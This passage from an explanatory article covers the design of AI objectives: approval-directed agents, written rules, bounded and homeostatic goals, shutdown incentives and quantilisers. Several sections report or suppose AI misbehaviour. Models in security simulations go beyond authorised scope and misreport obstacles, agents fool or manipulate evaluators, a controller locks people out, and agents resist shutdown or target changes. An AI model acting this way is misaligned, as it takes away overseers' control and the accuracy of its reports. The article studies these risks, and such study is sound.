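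Training can end up rewarding outcomes again when it scores a longer stretch of work. If developers reward a chatbot for a whole conversation, an early reply can earn credit for making the user easier to please later. An agent may run hundreds of commands before it submits one final response. If raters see only that response, or an automatic test checks only whether the program runs, the score depends little on how the agent did the work.

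Some researchers propose showing raters the simulated consequences of a response, so that a pleasant but useless answer no longer scores well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this could remedy flattery but warn that rewarding consequences brings back the incentive for multi-step schemes. They would rather keep judging actions in advance and find other ways to help raters recognize flattery.

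### Plans that fool the evaluator

Even a rating of an action depends on a person's opinion, so an agent can look for ways to get a high rating it doesn't deserve. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects on these grounds to any agent whose aim is a high evaluation. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work, he has a reason to search for anything that would impress her, including things unrelated to schoolwork. If she makes him care about working hard, he may still consider whether a plan is good, but his goal isn't to have the plan rated highly.

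The problem gets worse as the agent searches more widely. Suppose an overseer judges plans well, but one plan in every million is useless and still gets top marks. An agent that considers ten plans has a 0.001 per cent chance of finding such a plan. An agent that considers ten million is almost certain to find one, and will prefer it to any useful plan with a lower mark. An overseer who is right nearly all the time is therefore not reliable enough for an agent that picks the highest-marked plan from a very large number.

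Turner's objection is about the agent's goals. It doesn't rule out training on ratings, since an agent trained that way may come to care about the work itself. He also accepts that the danger is small if the agent can choose from only a few actions. But if an action can be several paragraphs of text, he expects a clever agent to find wording that misleads the overseer.

Christiano anticipates part of this in his essay. Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that maximises his approval might find and take that action. Christiano proposes applying approval to the agent's internal decisions as well. Hugh would not approve of searching for gaps in his understanding, so the agent would never begin the search. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the proposal is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent this way without goals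 forming inside it.

Byrnes gives a different reply in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), drawing on an argument by Abram Demski. An agent that wants a high rating tomorrow has a reason to deceive or brainwash the overseer today. Byrnes's proposed design instead submits each plan to the overseer as he is now, and the overseer would be appalled by a plan to brainwash him. Byrnes compares this to a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values honesty. The man would love that person's praise, but the thought of winning it by deceit already repels him.

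This answers the worry about changing the overseer, but not the one about plans that the overseer already misjudges. Byrnes himself describes two further problems and offers no solution to either. First, an AI system would consider far more plans than people could inspect, so it would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, and nobody knows what would happen where the two disagree. Second, the stand-in would be limited to the overseer's knowledge, so it could not assess a plan that depends on physics the overseer has never heard of.

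A designer can avoid the whole problem by letting the agent choose only from actions that people have already checked. The agent then has nothing to exploit, but it can do only what people could have specified themselves.

### Written rules of conduct

Developers also use documents in training that describe how a language model should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the values and judgement Claude should bring to a situation. It also lists a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and do not instruct it to stop other people from making such weapons, so Claude can comply with all of them at once by declining to act.

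OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's most basic rules override the instructions of a company using the model, which in turn override a user's. In September 2025, OpenAI added rules about the scope of tasks that models carry out on their own. Scope covers the subgoals a model may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must stop and ask.

Other methods can also use such documents to judge actions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an AI system could provide the approval in MONA by checking each step against written principles.

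Rules have two familiar weaknesses. A system can obey the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose. For example, an office assistant told to ask before deleting a file could replace the contents with a blank page. A system given only rules also has no instruction to bring about a good outcome, as with the greenhouse controller whose vent motor seized. Anthropic relies on judgement partly because of these weaknesses, but judgement is harder to check than a rule. A person can look through a log for deleted files, but to decide whether the assistant acted sensibly, they have to know what it knew and what the user wanted.

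### Keeping to what was authorised

Rules about permitted actions help only if the system follows them. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

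GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This would have counted as good conduct under a rule that only required the model to ask.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But AI agents have also gone beyond their instructions outside simulations. AISI separately ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its safeguards, took the other two.

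By contrast, in OpenAI's own tests of more ordinary work in realistic browsing and office settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may well respect limits when it handles documents and ignore them when its task is to break into systems. OpenAI cautioned in a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

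OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles. One would expect this tension if training rewards finished tasks more than restraint, but OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause.

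About two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An overseer who judges the model's actions from those reports would approve work they might have stopped if given a fuller account.

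## Does asking for a range instead of a maximum end the optimising?

Designers who don't want to judge every action can still score the state of the world, but use a score that peaks at a chosen value or stays flat across a range, so that more of a good thing eventually stops raising the score. Living bodies regulate themselves in roughly this way, which biologists call homeostasis. For example, a healthy person's temperature stays close to 37 °C, and 40 °C is no better.

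### Reward as a return to normal

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model an animal that learns by trial and error to keep its body in order. The animal has several internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with its own setpoint. A quantity called the drive, D, measures how far the variables are from their setpoints:

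D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current value of the first variable, h₁* is its setpoint, and n and m determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for any outcome is the fall in the drive that it causes:

reward = D before − D after

Take a single variable with n = 2 and m = 1, so that the drive is the squared deviation. An animal that is 3 units short of water has a drive of 9. The first unit it drinks reduces the drive to 4 and gives a reward of 5, the second gives 3 and the third gives 1. A fourth unit takes the animal past its setpoint and gives a reward of -1. Each unit is therefore worth less than the one before, and drinking eventually does harm.

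Without discounting, these rewards telescope as potential-based bonuses do, so only the drive at the start and the drive at the end matter. An animal that goes thirsty for a week and then drinks earns as much as one that drinks straight away. Discounting changes this:

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its drive low after that, especially in the early steps. Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising discounted reward and minimising discounted deviation from the setpoints lead to the same behaviour. Potential-based bonuses include an extra γ to cancel this kind of incentive, but here the incentive is the purpose of the reward.

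The animal also has reason to act while all its variables are at their setpoints. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, researchers gave animals a signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated animals learned this too, because preparing for a disturbance reduces the total deviation from the setpoints. An AI system of this kind could likewise act a great deal before any variable leaves its setpoint.

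A small error in the reward shifts the point at which the animal stops eating. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for tasty food that doesn't depend on need. If the drive is the squared deviation from the setpoint and the bonus is 4 per unit, an animal that is already full gains 3 from one more unit and 1 from the next, but would lose 1 on the third, so it stops two units above the setpoint. If the drive rose by only 1 for every unit of excess, the bonus would always outweigh it and the animal would never stop eating. A setpoint therefore guarantees a limit only if the penalty for excess eventually outgrows whatever else the agent gains from it.

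### Two small deviations or one large one

Squaring the deviations also makes an agent work on whichever quantity is further off target. Suppose a greenhouse controller can leave both the temperature and the humidity 2 units off, or get the temperature exactly right and leave the humidity 4 units off. The deviations add up to 4 in both cases, but their squares add up to 2² + 2² = 8 in the first case and 0² + 4² = 16 in the second. Reducing a deviation from 4 to 3 lowers the squared total by 7, while reducing one from 2 to 1 lowers it by only 3.

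Squaring the deviation also makes an agent cautious. A steady deviation of 2 gives a penalty of 4, while an even chance of 0 or 4 gives an average penalty of 8. In another simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an animal choosing between two compartments that provided the same amount of food on average learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

### Matching a desired distribution

A designer may want a greenhouse to spend some hours warm and others cool, which a single setpoint cannot express. The objective can then specify a desired distribution over states, p*(s), which gives the share of time the world should spend in each state s. The agent tries to make the actual shares, d(s), match it. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

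KL(d ‖ p*) = Σ d(s) log(d(s) / p*(s))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the grower wants warm air 60 per cent of the time and cool air 40 per cent. A controller that keeps the greenhouse warm all the time has a divergence of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. One that divides the time as the grower wants has a divergence of 0. If the controller instead received log p*(s) as a reward every hour, it would average −0.51 by keeping the air always warm and −0.67 by dividing the time correctly. It would therefore never let the air cool. The divergence avoids this because it also counts the entropy of d, a measure of how widely the agent's time is spread over different states:

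KL(d ‖ p*) = average of −log p*(s) − entropy of d

Keramati and Gutkin connect this kind of description to setpoints by proposing that the probability of finding an animal in an internal state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive. States are less probable the farther they are from the setpoints, so keeping the drive low amounts to staying in probable states. Keeping the drive low leaves out the entropy term, however, so the animal aims for the setpoint itself rather than the whole spread of probable states.

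Two practical problems remain. The shares don't determine the order of events, so a greenhouse that is cool by day and warm by night could match the grower's numbers unless the state includes the time of day. And if the grower gives frost a desired share of exactly zero, any chance of frost makes the divergence infinite. A controller that minimised the divergence would sacrifice anything else to reduce that chance to zero.

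### Agents that avoid surprise

An agent can look for stable conditions even if nobody has given it a desired distribution. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to avoid surprise. During each episode, the agent keeps a running estimate p of how common each state has been so far, and its reward for reaching state s is log p(s). Reaching a state with an estimated probability of one half gives a reward of −0.69, and reaching one with a probability of one in a hundred gives −4.6. The agent then updates its estimate, so it does best by finding a condition it can keep returning to.

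In the video game Tetris, complete rows of blocks disappear, and the player loses if the blocks pile up too high. The surprise-avoiding agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward for the game, and matched an agent trained to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for novelty made increasingly varied piles of blocks and played worse over time. In the shooting game Doom, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge fireballs. A surprise-avoiding simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while novelty-seeking ones jumped off.

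The agent will also accept some surprise now to avoid more later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it learned to search for doors whose positions changed from one episode to the next, because they led to a room the enemies couldn't enter. But it only explored enough to find that room after the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

All of these environments become disorderly if the agent does nothing. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts. They note that in a static environment an agent may "trivially find low entropy policies", meaning it can avoid surprise by doing almost nothing.

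Critics of theories that explain animal behaviour as avoiding surprise make a similar point, known as the dark-room objection. A creature that wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. A possible reply, based on Keramati and Gutkin's model, is that an animal in a dark room gets hungry, and extreme hunger is an improbable state for an animal that survives. The animal leaves because its needs, not just its recent experience, determine which states count as normal. An AI system has no such needs unless its designer supplies them. Berseth and colleagues tried a simple version of this by starting the Tetris agent's estimate with pictures of desired boards, and the agent then arranged blocks in similar patterns.

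### Keeping people out of the greenhouse

The objection is more troubling when a system controls its surroundings well enough to suppress change. Suppose the greenhouse controller also operates the door lock. The grower lets in cold air on every visit, so locking the grower out would keep the temperature steadier.

Squared deviations always give the controller some reason to do this, because

average squared deviation = (average − target)² + variance

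The variance measures how much the quantity fluctuates. Even if the average is exactly on target, the controller can improve its score by reducing the fluctuations. It gains less from doing so when the target is a range. Suppose soil moisture varies around 35 per cent in a bell curve, and the grower will accept anything from 30 to 40 per cent.

| Standard deviation of soil moisture | Average squared deviation from 35 per cent | Chance of being outside 30–40 per cent |
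|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 1.2% |
| 1 point | 1 | 0.00006% |
| 0.5 points | 0.25 | practically 0 |

Reducing the standard deviation from 1 point to half a point still removes three quarters of the squared penalty, but it makes almost no difference to a controller that only has to stay within the range. A wide range therefore lets people come and go. The incentive returns if the visits are large enough to push the moisture or temperature out of range, or if the controller gives great weight to very small probabilities.

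### The case for several bounded goals

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, independent researcher Roland Pihlakas recommends giving AI systems several goals of this kind at once. Each goal has a setpoint, and the system tries to minimise the weighted sum of the squared deviations from the setpoints. The goals can include safety goals, such as keeping the number of people harmed at a setpoint of zero.

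Pihlakas expects that such a system could not compensate for neglecting one goal by pushing another to an extreme, just as eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink. This is because larger deviations are penalised more heavily. The system could stop once it had met all its goals, so one told to make 100 paperclips would stop at about 100. He also thinks it would have little reason to resist shutdown or new instructions, both because it has nothing left to gain once its goals are met and because its designers have built it to expect that setpoints may change.

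Pihlakas lists several open problems. A system that must balance two needs exactly could waste its time going back and forth between them, so it has to decide how long it may neglect one. A goal that can never be met might absorb all the system's effort because it remains the furthest from its setpoint. If one deviation is stuck near 100 and another is at 5, lowering the first by one unit would reduce the sum of squared deviations by about 199, while lowering the second would reduce it by only 9. Pihlakas suggests that the system must sometimes give up on a goal. Many useful goals, such as earning money, also have no natural setpoint. He proposes diminishing returns for these, so that each additional unit counts for less than the one before.

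### Testing language models on bounded goals

Some researchers assume that language models are less prone to runaway optimisation than agents trained to maximise a reward, because language models learn mainly by predicting text. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this on two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model received a simple task described in words and replied with one or two whole numbers at each step. It then received the results, with a separate reward for each objective and the full history of its choices. Each model did ten 100-step runs of every task.

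| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest from a stock that grows back | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| One setpoint | Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two setpoints | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both models sometimes pushed one quantity far above its target |
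| Two growing totals | Divide up to ten units a step between two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance | Both models often put everything into one total |

Runaway behaviour here meant steadily pushing a quantity far beyond its useful value or target range. In the accelerating form, the amount the model took also grew at almost every step. The researchers identified these patterns by reading the logs and did not report how often each occurred. Some runs went well to the end, and in many others the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before it went wrong.

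In the tasks with setpoints, the model earned a point for every unit it consumed. It lost nothing while a quantity was within 10 units of its target, but further away it lost 10 points for every unit of deviation. In the most extreme published example, GPT-4o mini started well and then consumed more and more of the second resource, ending almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. In step 99 it earned 325 points for consuming 325 units and lost more than 100,000 for the excess. In a run with two growing totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first total at every step from the eleventh onwards. It earned less than 1 point for its last harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance.

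The models were therefore not exploiting a flaw in the reward, since they would have scored far better by behaving as the researchers wanted. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models may fall back on maximising under uncertainty or may imitate their own earlier answers. The logs contain some support for imitation. During one acceleration, GPT-4o mini consumed 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units in successive steps, and so appears to have been continuing a sequence. In another run, when the second quantity was already more than 200 units above target, the model consumed 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units of it, although a maximiser would have no reason to count down. In the sustainability task, GPT-4o mini kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 even though the stock was full and would have supported 5 every time.

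Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report, in an online summary of *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that models that went wrong usually did not recover. Explicitly telling the models to balance the two totals improved results considerably, although failures still occurred. Newer models are much more capable and might do better. The models had also not been trained on the bounded goals they were given in the tests. The tests show that describing a range to an agent does not guarantee that it will keep to that range, but they can't show how an agent that actually pursued one would behave.

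### Never quite certain

An agent with a bounded goal can still maximise the probability of meeting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a powerful AI system that must make a fixed number of paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly. If it has no other goal, it keeps checking and may acquire enormous resources to count more reliably.

Suppose the system that has to make 100 paperclips scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. After the first count, the chance of an undetected mistake is 1 in 1,000. A second count would find and fix nearly all such mistakes, raising the expected score by about 0.001. A third might raise it by 0.000001. The gains soon become tiny but never reach zero, so checking again always gives a higher expected score than stopping. Accepting anything from 95 to 105 paperclips makes failure less likely, but a broken counter or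 a thief could still cause it, so the system still has a reason to keep checking.

A penalty for effort gives the system a reason to stop, as it did for the robot vacuum cleaner that lost a point for each move. Pihlakas similarly proposes diminishing returns for safety checks, so that a system doesn't use up the world's resources confirming that it has harmed nobody. The penalty has to cover every way of trying harder, because a system penalised only for its own electricity use could have another machine do the counting. A penalty for effort also makes harmful shortcuts attractive when they take less effort than the proper method.

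Designers can also set a time limit, so that only what happens before midnight counts. The system then gains nothing by guarding its paperclips for centuries, but it also has no reason to preserve anything for later. A greenhouse controller with this limit might empty the water tank at 11 p.m. to keep the soil moist for one more hour, leaving no water for the morning. Until midnight, it would still do whatever raised its score. Satisficing designs instead change how the agent chooses, so that it can accept a good enough plan without looking for a better one.

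### Ten thousand days of moist soil

Maintenance goals give an agent a continuing reason to avoid shutdown. If an agent earns 1 point for each day that a condition holds, up to 10,000 days, and stops earning points when it is off, it loses up to 9,900 points by being shut down on day 100. An agent that only had to bring about the condition once, and did so on day 90, would lose nothing. Discounting reduces the loss. With γ = 0.9 per day, all the remaining days together are worth at most 10 points on day 100. But the agent would still lose points by being shut down, and it now gives very little weight to damage that appears a year later.

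How much the agent loses also depends on what happens to the world and to the score after the shutdown. Suppose soil moisture is in range on 99 per cent of days with the controller running and on 50 per cent without it. The table shows the expected score for the remaining 9,900 days.

| How the score works | Controller stays on | Controller shut down | What a maximiser prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
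| +1 for each day in range, counted to the end | 9,801 | 4,950 | Staying on |
| −1 for each day out of range, counted to the end | −99 | −4,950 | Staying on |
| +1 for each day in range, counted until shutdown | 9,801 | 0 | Staying on |
| −1 for each day out of range, counted until shutdown | −99 | 0 | Shutting down |

Pihlakas's claim that an agent at equilibrium has little reason to resist shutdown is therefore not generally true. It is plausible if the condition would last without the agent, or if scoring stops at shutdown and the agent expects almost no penalties from staying on. In the second case, though, the agent has a slight reason to get itself switched off. If scoring continues after shutdown and the condition depends on the agent, an agent at equilibrium still has a reason to stay on.

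Changing the target raises a related difficulty. Suppose the grower wants to lower the target for soil moisture from 35 to 20 per cent. Soil at 20 per cent has a squared deviation of 225 under the old target, so a controller that plans by that target has a reason to prevent the change. The designer could score the controller against whatever target is current. This would remove its reason to defend the old target but give it a reason to talk the grower into one that is easy to maintain. Pihlakas says that a system should neither resist nor cause such changes, and that researchers still have to work out and test the details.

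### No preference between a short run and a long one

In the table, the controller would be indifferent only if staying on and shutting down tied exactly. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) cites two theorems according to which such ties are rare if an agent's preferences are complete and some other conditions that look harmless hold. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long run, even a slight improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown.

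Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences instead. By his definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, somebody might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, and still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chips.

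Thornley's proposal is called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories of different lengths, no matter how much better one of them is. Thornley proves that this, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. It behaves roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when people switch it off.

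Suppose an agent makes one paperclip a day and wants as many as possible. People will probably switch it off after 100 days, but it could use 10 paperclips to jam the switch and then run for 10,000 days. An ordinary maximiser jams the switch. A POST-agent compares runs of equal length. Jamming would leave it with 90 paperclips instead of 100 in a 100-day run, and 9,990 instead of 10,000 in a 10,000-day run, so it leaves the switch alone. This works even if the agent's goal is a bad one, which is why Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

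To train such an agent, developers reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Suppose it does a task twice, each time in either a short run or a long one, and earns 1 point for a new length but only half a point for a repeated one. If it always chooses the long run, it earns 1.5 points. It can't deliberately alternate, because it doesn't know what it chose the first time. If it chooses at random, it repeats a length half the time and earns 1.75 points on average. Choosing randomly between lengths is therefore the best policy, and the agent still earns more by doing the task well at whichever length it chooses.

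Thornley and his coauthors tried this method on some simple reinforcement learning agents. He says it worked well there, and presents the result as promising rather than conclusive. Agents this simple can't hide their behaviour or manipulate anyone, so the tests don't cover the resistance he fears from advanced systems.

Thornley also answers the worry that an agent with incomplete preferences could lose out through a series of bad trades, as the customer did with the pizzas, and might therefore complete its preferences by itself. The agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choices then depend on the past, but he replies that building a safe agent depends on whether the agent can do this, not on whether doing so is rational.

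The protection works only if the agent has to give up something it values to resist shutdown. If it could jam the switch without giving anything up, an agent with no preference either way might do so at random. For the same reason, it wouldn't give anything up to repair a switch that broke by accident. Thornley leaves a requirement to make such repairs out of his proposal, although stricter definitions of corrigibility include it. POST also doesn't change what the agent does before shutdown. A greenhouse controller trained this way could still lock the grower out to keep the air steady. It wouldn't resist being shut down, but someone would have to find out about the lock and reach the switch.

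## Can an agent be built that does not maximise?

A system that keeps recounting its 100 paperclips has a modest goal, but it still always takes the action with the highest expected score. Designers could change this decision rule instead of the objective.

Shah's construction shows that an observer can describe any behaviour, after the fact, as maximising some function. So whether an agent is a maximiser must depend on how it decides. A maximiser takes an objective and searches for the action that scores highest under it. Researchers have proposed agents that stop at the first acceptable plan, choose partly at random, or aim for an average score they could easily exceed.

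### Stopping at good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that meets a set standard, which he called an aspiration level. Someone selling a car might take the first offer above £5,000 and ignore later callers. The finance paper *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* applies the idea to investments and argues that people often find it much more natural to name a target than to specify how much risk they can tolerate.

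An AI system's standard can be a level of expected utility. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 point and has a threshold of 9 points. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it can stop without counting them again.

The threshold determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the agent chooses. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of 10, so it passes, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. A plan to turn a continent into paperclips passes too. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its behaviour depends on the order in which it considers plans.

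Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that one plan acceptable to a satisficer is to become a maximiser. An agent that maximises paperclips will make at least as many on average as one that satisfices. So if a satisficer can reach its threshold, it can normally do so by rewriting itself as a maximiser. For an agent that can edit its own code, this may be easier than working out a detailed plan. The argument shows only that the satisficer's threshold gives it no reason to avoid doing this, not that it will do it.

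A satisficer that has already reached its threshold gains nothing by becoming a maximiser, but one that hasn't may need to become one, as one of Armstrong's readers showed with a game. The agent's threshold is an expected 9 paperclips. If a coin lands tails, it gets 8. If the coin lands heads, it is offered 9, and if it refuses, it gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, so it expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficer could also reach its threshold by committing in advance to refuse the 9, but it would then play exactly as a maximiser does.

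### Choosing from the best hundredth

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser specifies how to choose among good plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted pattern of behaviour, such as that of human traders. It ranks the actions by the stated objective, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under D. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes this as a mixture of imitation and optimisation. With q = 1, the quantiliser imitates the traders. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that a trader might take.

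With q = 0.01, the quantiliser discards the worst 99 per cent of the distribution and makes the remaining actions 100 times as likely. In general, its probability Q(a) of choosing action a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more and need not appear in the objective. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

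The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. On average, the quantiliser therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm as the traders.

Suppose a trading program picks one strategy, and harm is 1 if the strategy causes a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that human strategies cause a crash with probability 0.001. The table shows the limits for different values of q.

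| Fraction q | Strategies the program chooses from | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | Most profitable 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | Most profitable 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | Most profitable 0.1% | 1 |

With q = 0.01, the chance of a crash reaches 0.1 only if all the strategies that cause one are among the most profitable 1 per cent. They would then make up a tenth of the strategies the program chooses from. If they are no more profitable than the others, the chance remains 0.001. The designer needs to know how often the traders cause harm, but not which strategies are dangerous.

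Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee if the designer knows only this average about the harm. Any rule that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution does worse if all the harm comes from that action. If the rule allows an action that people never take, the harm has no limit.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound applies to a single choice. Suppose a crash requires three unusual trades in a row, and human traders make each one 1 per cent of the time, independently, so they make all three one time in a million. If each of these trades is among the most profitable 1 per cent at its step, a program that quantilises every trade separately may make all three every time. Over three steps, the factor of 100 becomes 100³, or a million. The program could instead choose a complete plan for the day from the best 1 per cent of plans,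 which would limit the chance of this sequence to one in 10,000. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the limit might not cover harm that builds up over several days.

A poor base distribution also weakens the guarantee. If the traders cause a crash 2 per cent of the time, the limit for q = 0.01 is 200 per cent, which rules out nothing. A base of random actions may be harmless but useless, since the best hundredth of a robot's random movements will not make a cup of tea. The traders' record is also weak evidence about a program that trades a thousand times as much money.

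Unmeasured benefits can offset unmeasured harm in an average. Suppose 99 in 100 human strategies each have an unmeasured benefit of 1, and the remaining one has an unmeasured harm of 99. The average unmeasured effect is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might always choose the harmful strategy. Carey proves that without an upper limit on such benefits, quantilising has no useful advantage over imitation or maximising in guaranteed performance. Imitation gives the best guarantee when the unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction.

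Carey compared quantilisers with imitators and maximisers in three simulated environments. In each, Carey gave the agents a misleading objective and judged them by a different one.

| Environment | Objective given to the agent | Intended objective | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | Be as far to the right as possible | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
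| One-legged hopping robot | Lean forward | Keep going and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | High score | High score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

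One possible reason is the amount of data. Carey had 3,835 recordings of the hopping task but only 380 of pinball. The best hundredth of the pinball recordings is about four games, which gives a neural network little to imitate. The guarantee also assumes that the quantiliser knows the base distribution exactly, while Carey's agents had to learn it from examples.

### Mild optimisation in trained models

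Developers can approximate a quantiliser without retraining a model. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online discussion, suggests drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best. For instance, a language model could write 100 answers, and a scoring program could keep the highest-scoring one. The program can select an answer only if the model writes it at least once in those 100 attempts, so the answer becomes at most 100 times as likely as in a single attempt. This is the same limit as for q = 0.01, but producing each final answer takes 100 attempts.

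The common penalty for moving far from a base policy uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average and therefore allows large changes to the probabilities of rare answers. Raising the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times as likely but adds only about 0.08 to the divergence. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to at most one in 10,000.

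Training a model to quantilise by itself is harder. In a reply to a reader of the research group Forethought's newsletter, an author calls this an open problem. The author proposes making AI systems risk-averse by giving them diminishing returns, but these systems would still maximise expected utility.

### Aspirations instead of objectives

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a more radical project called SatisfIA. Its premise is that designers must not let a powerful AI system maximise any function of the state or trajectory of the world, whether that function is the size of a crop or a score that peaks at a setpoint. Heitzig and his collaborators doubt that anyone could specify an objective that would be safe to maximise, or verify that a powerful system was following it. They might still allow a system to maximise some property of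 its own policy, such as how random its choices are.

Designers instead give the agent an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable values for some quantity. SatisfIA gives the example of a system that manages the climate and is told to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP.

The project's essay *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* shows the method with a household robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Walking always gets it there, but public transport gets it there two times in three and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it can buy three or six apples.

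The robot first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get after each action. It then compares these ranges with its instructions. The last two columns show its aspiration for each action if the household wants exactly 2.5 apples on average, or an average between 2 and 3.

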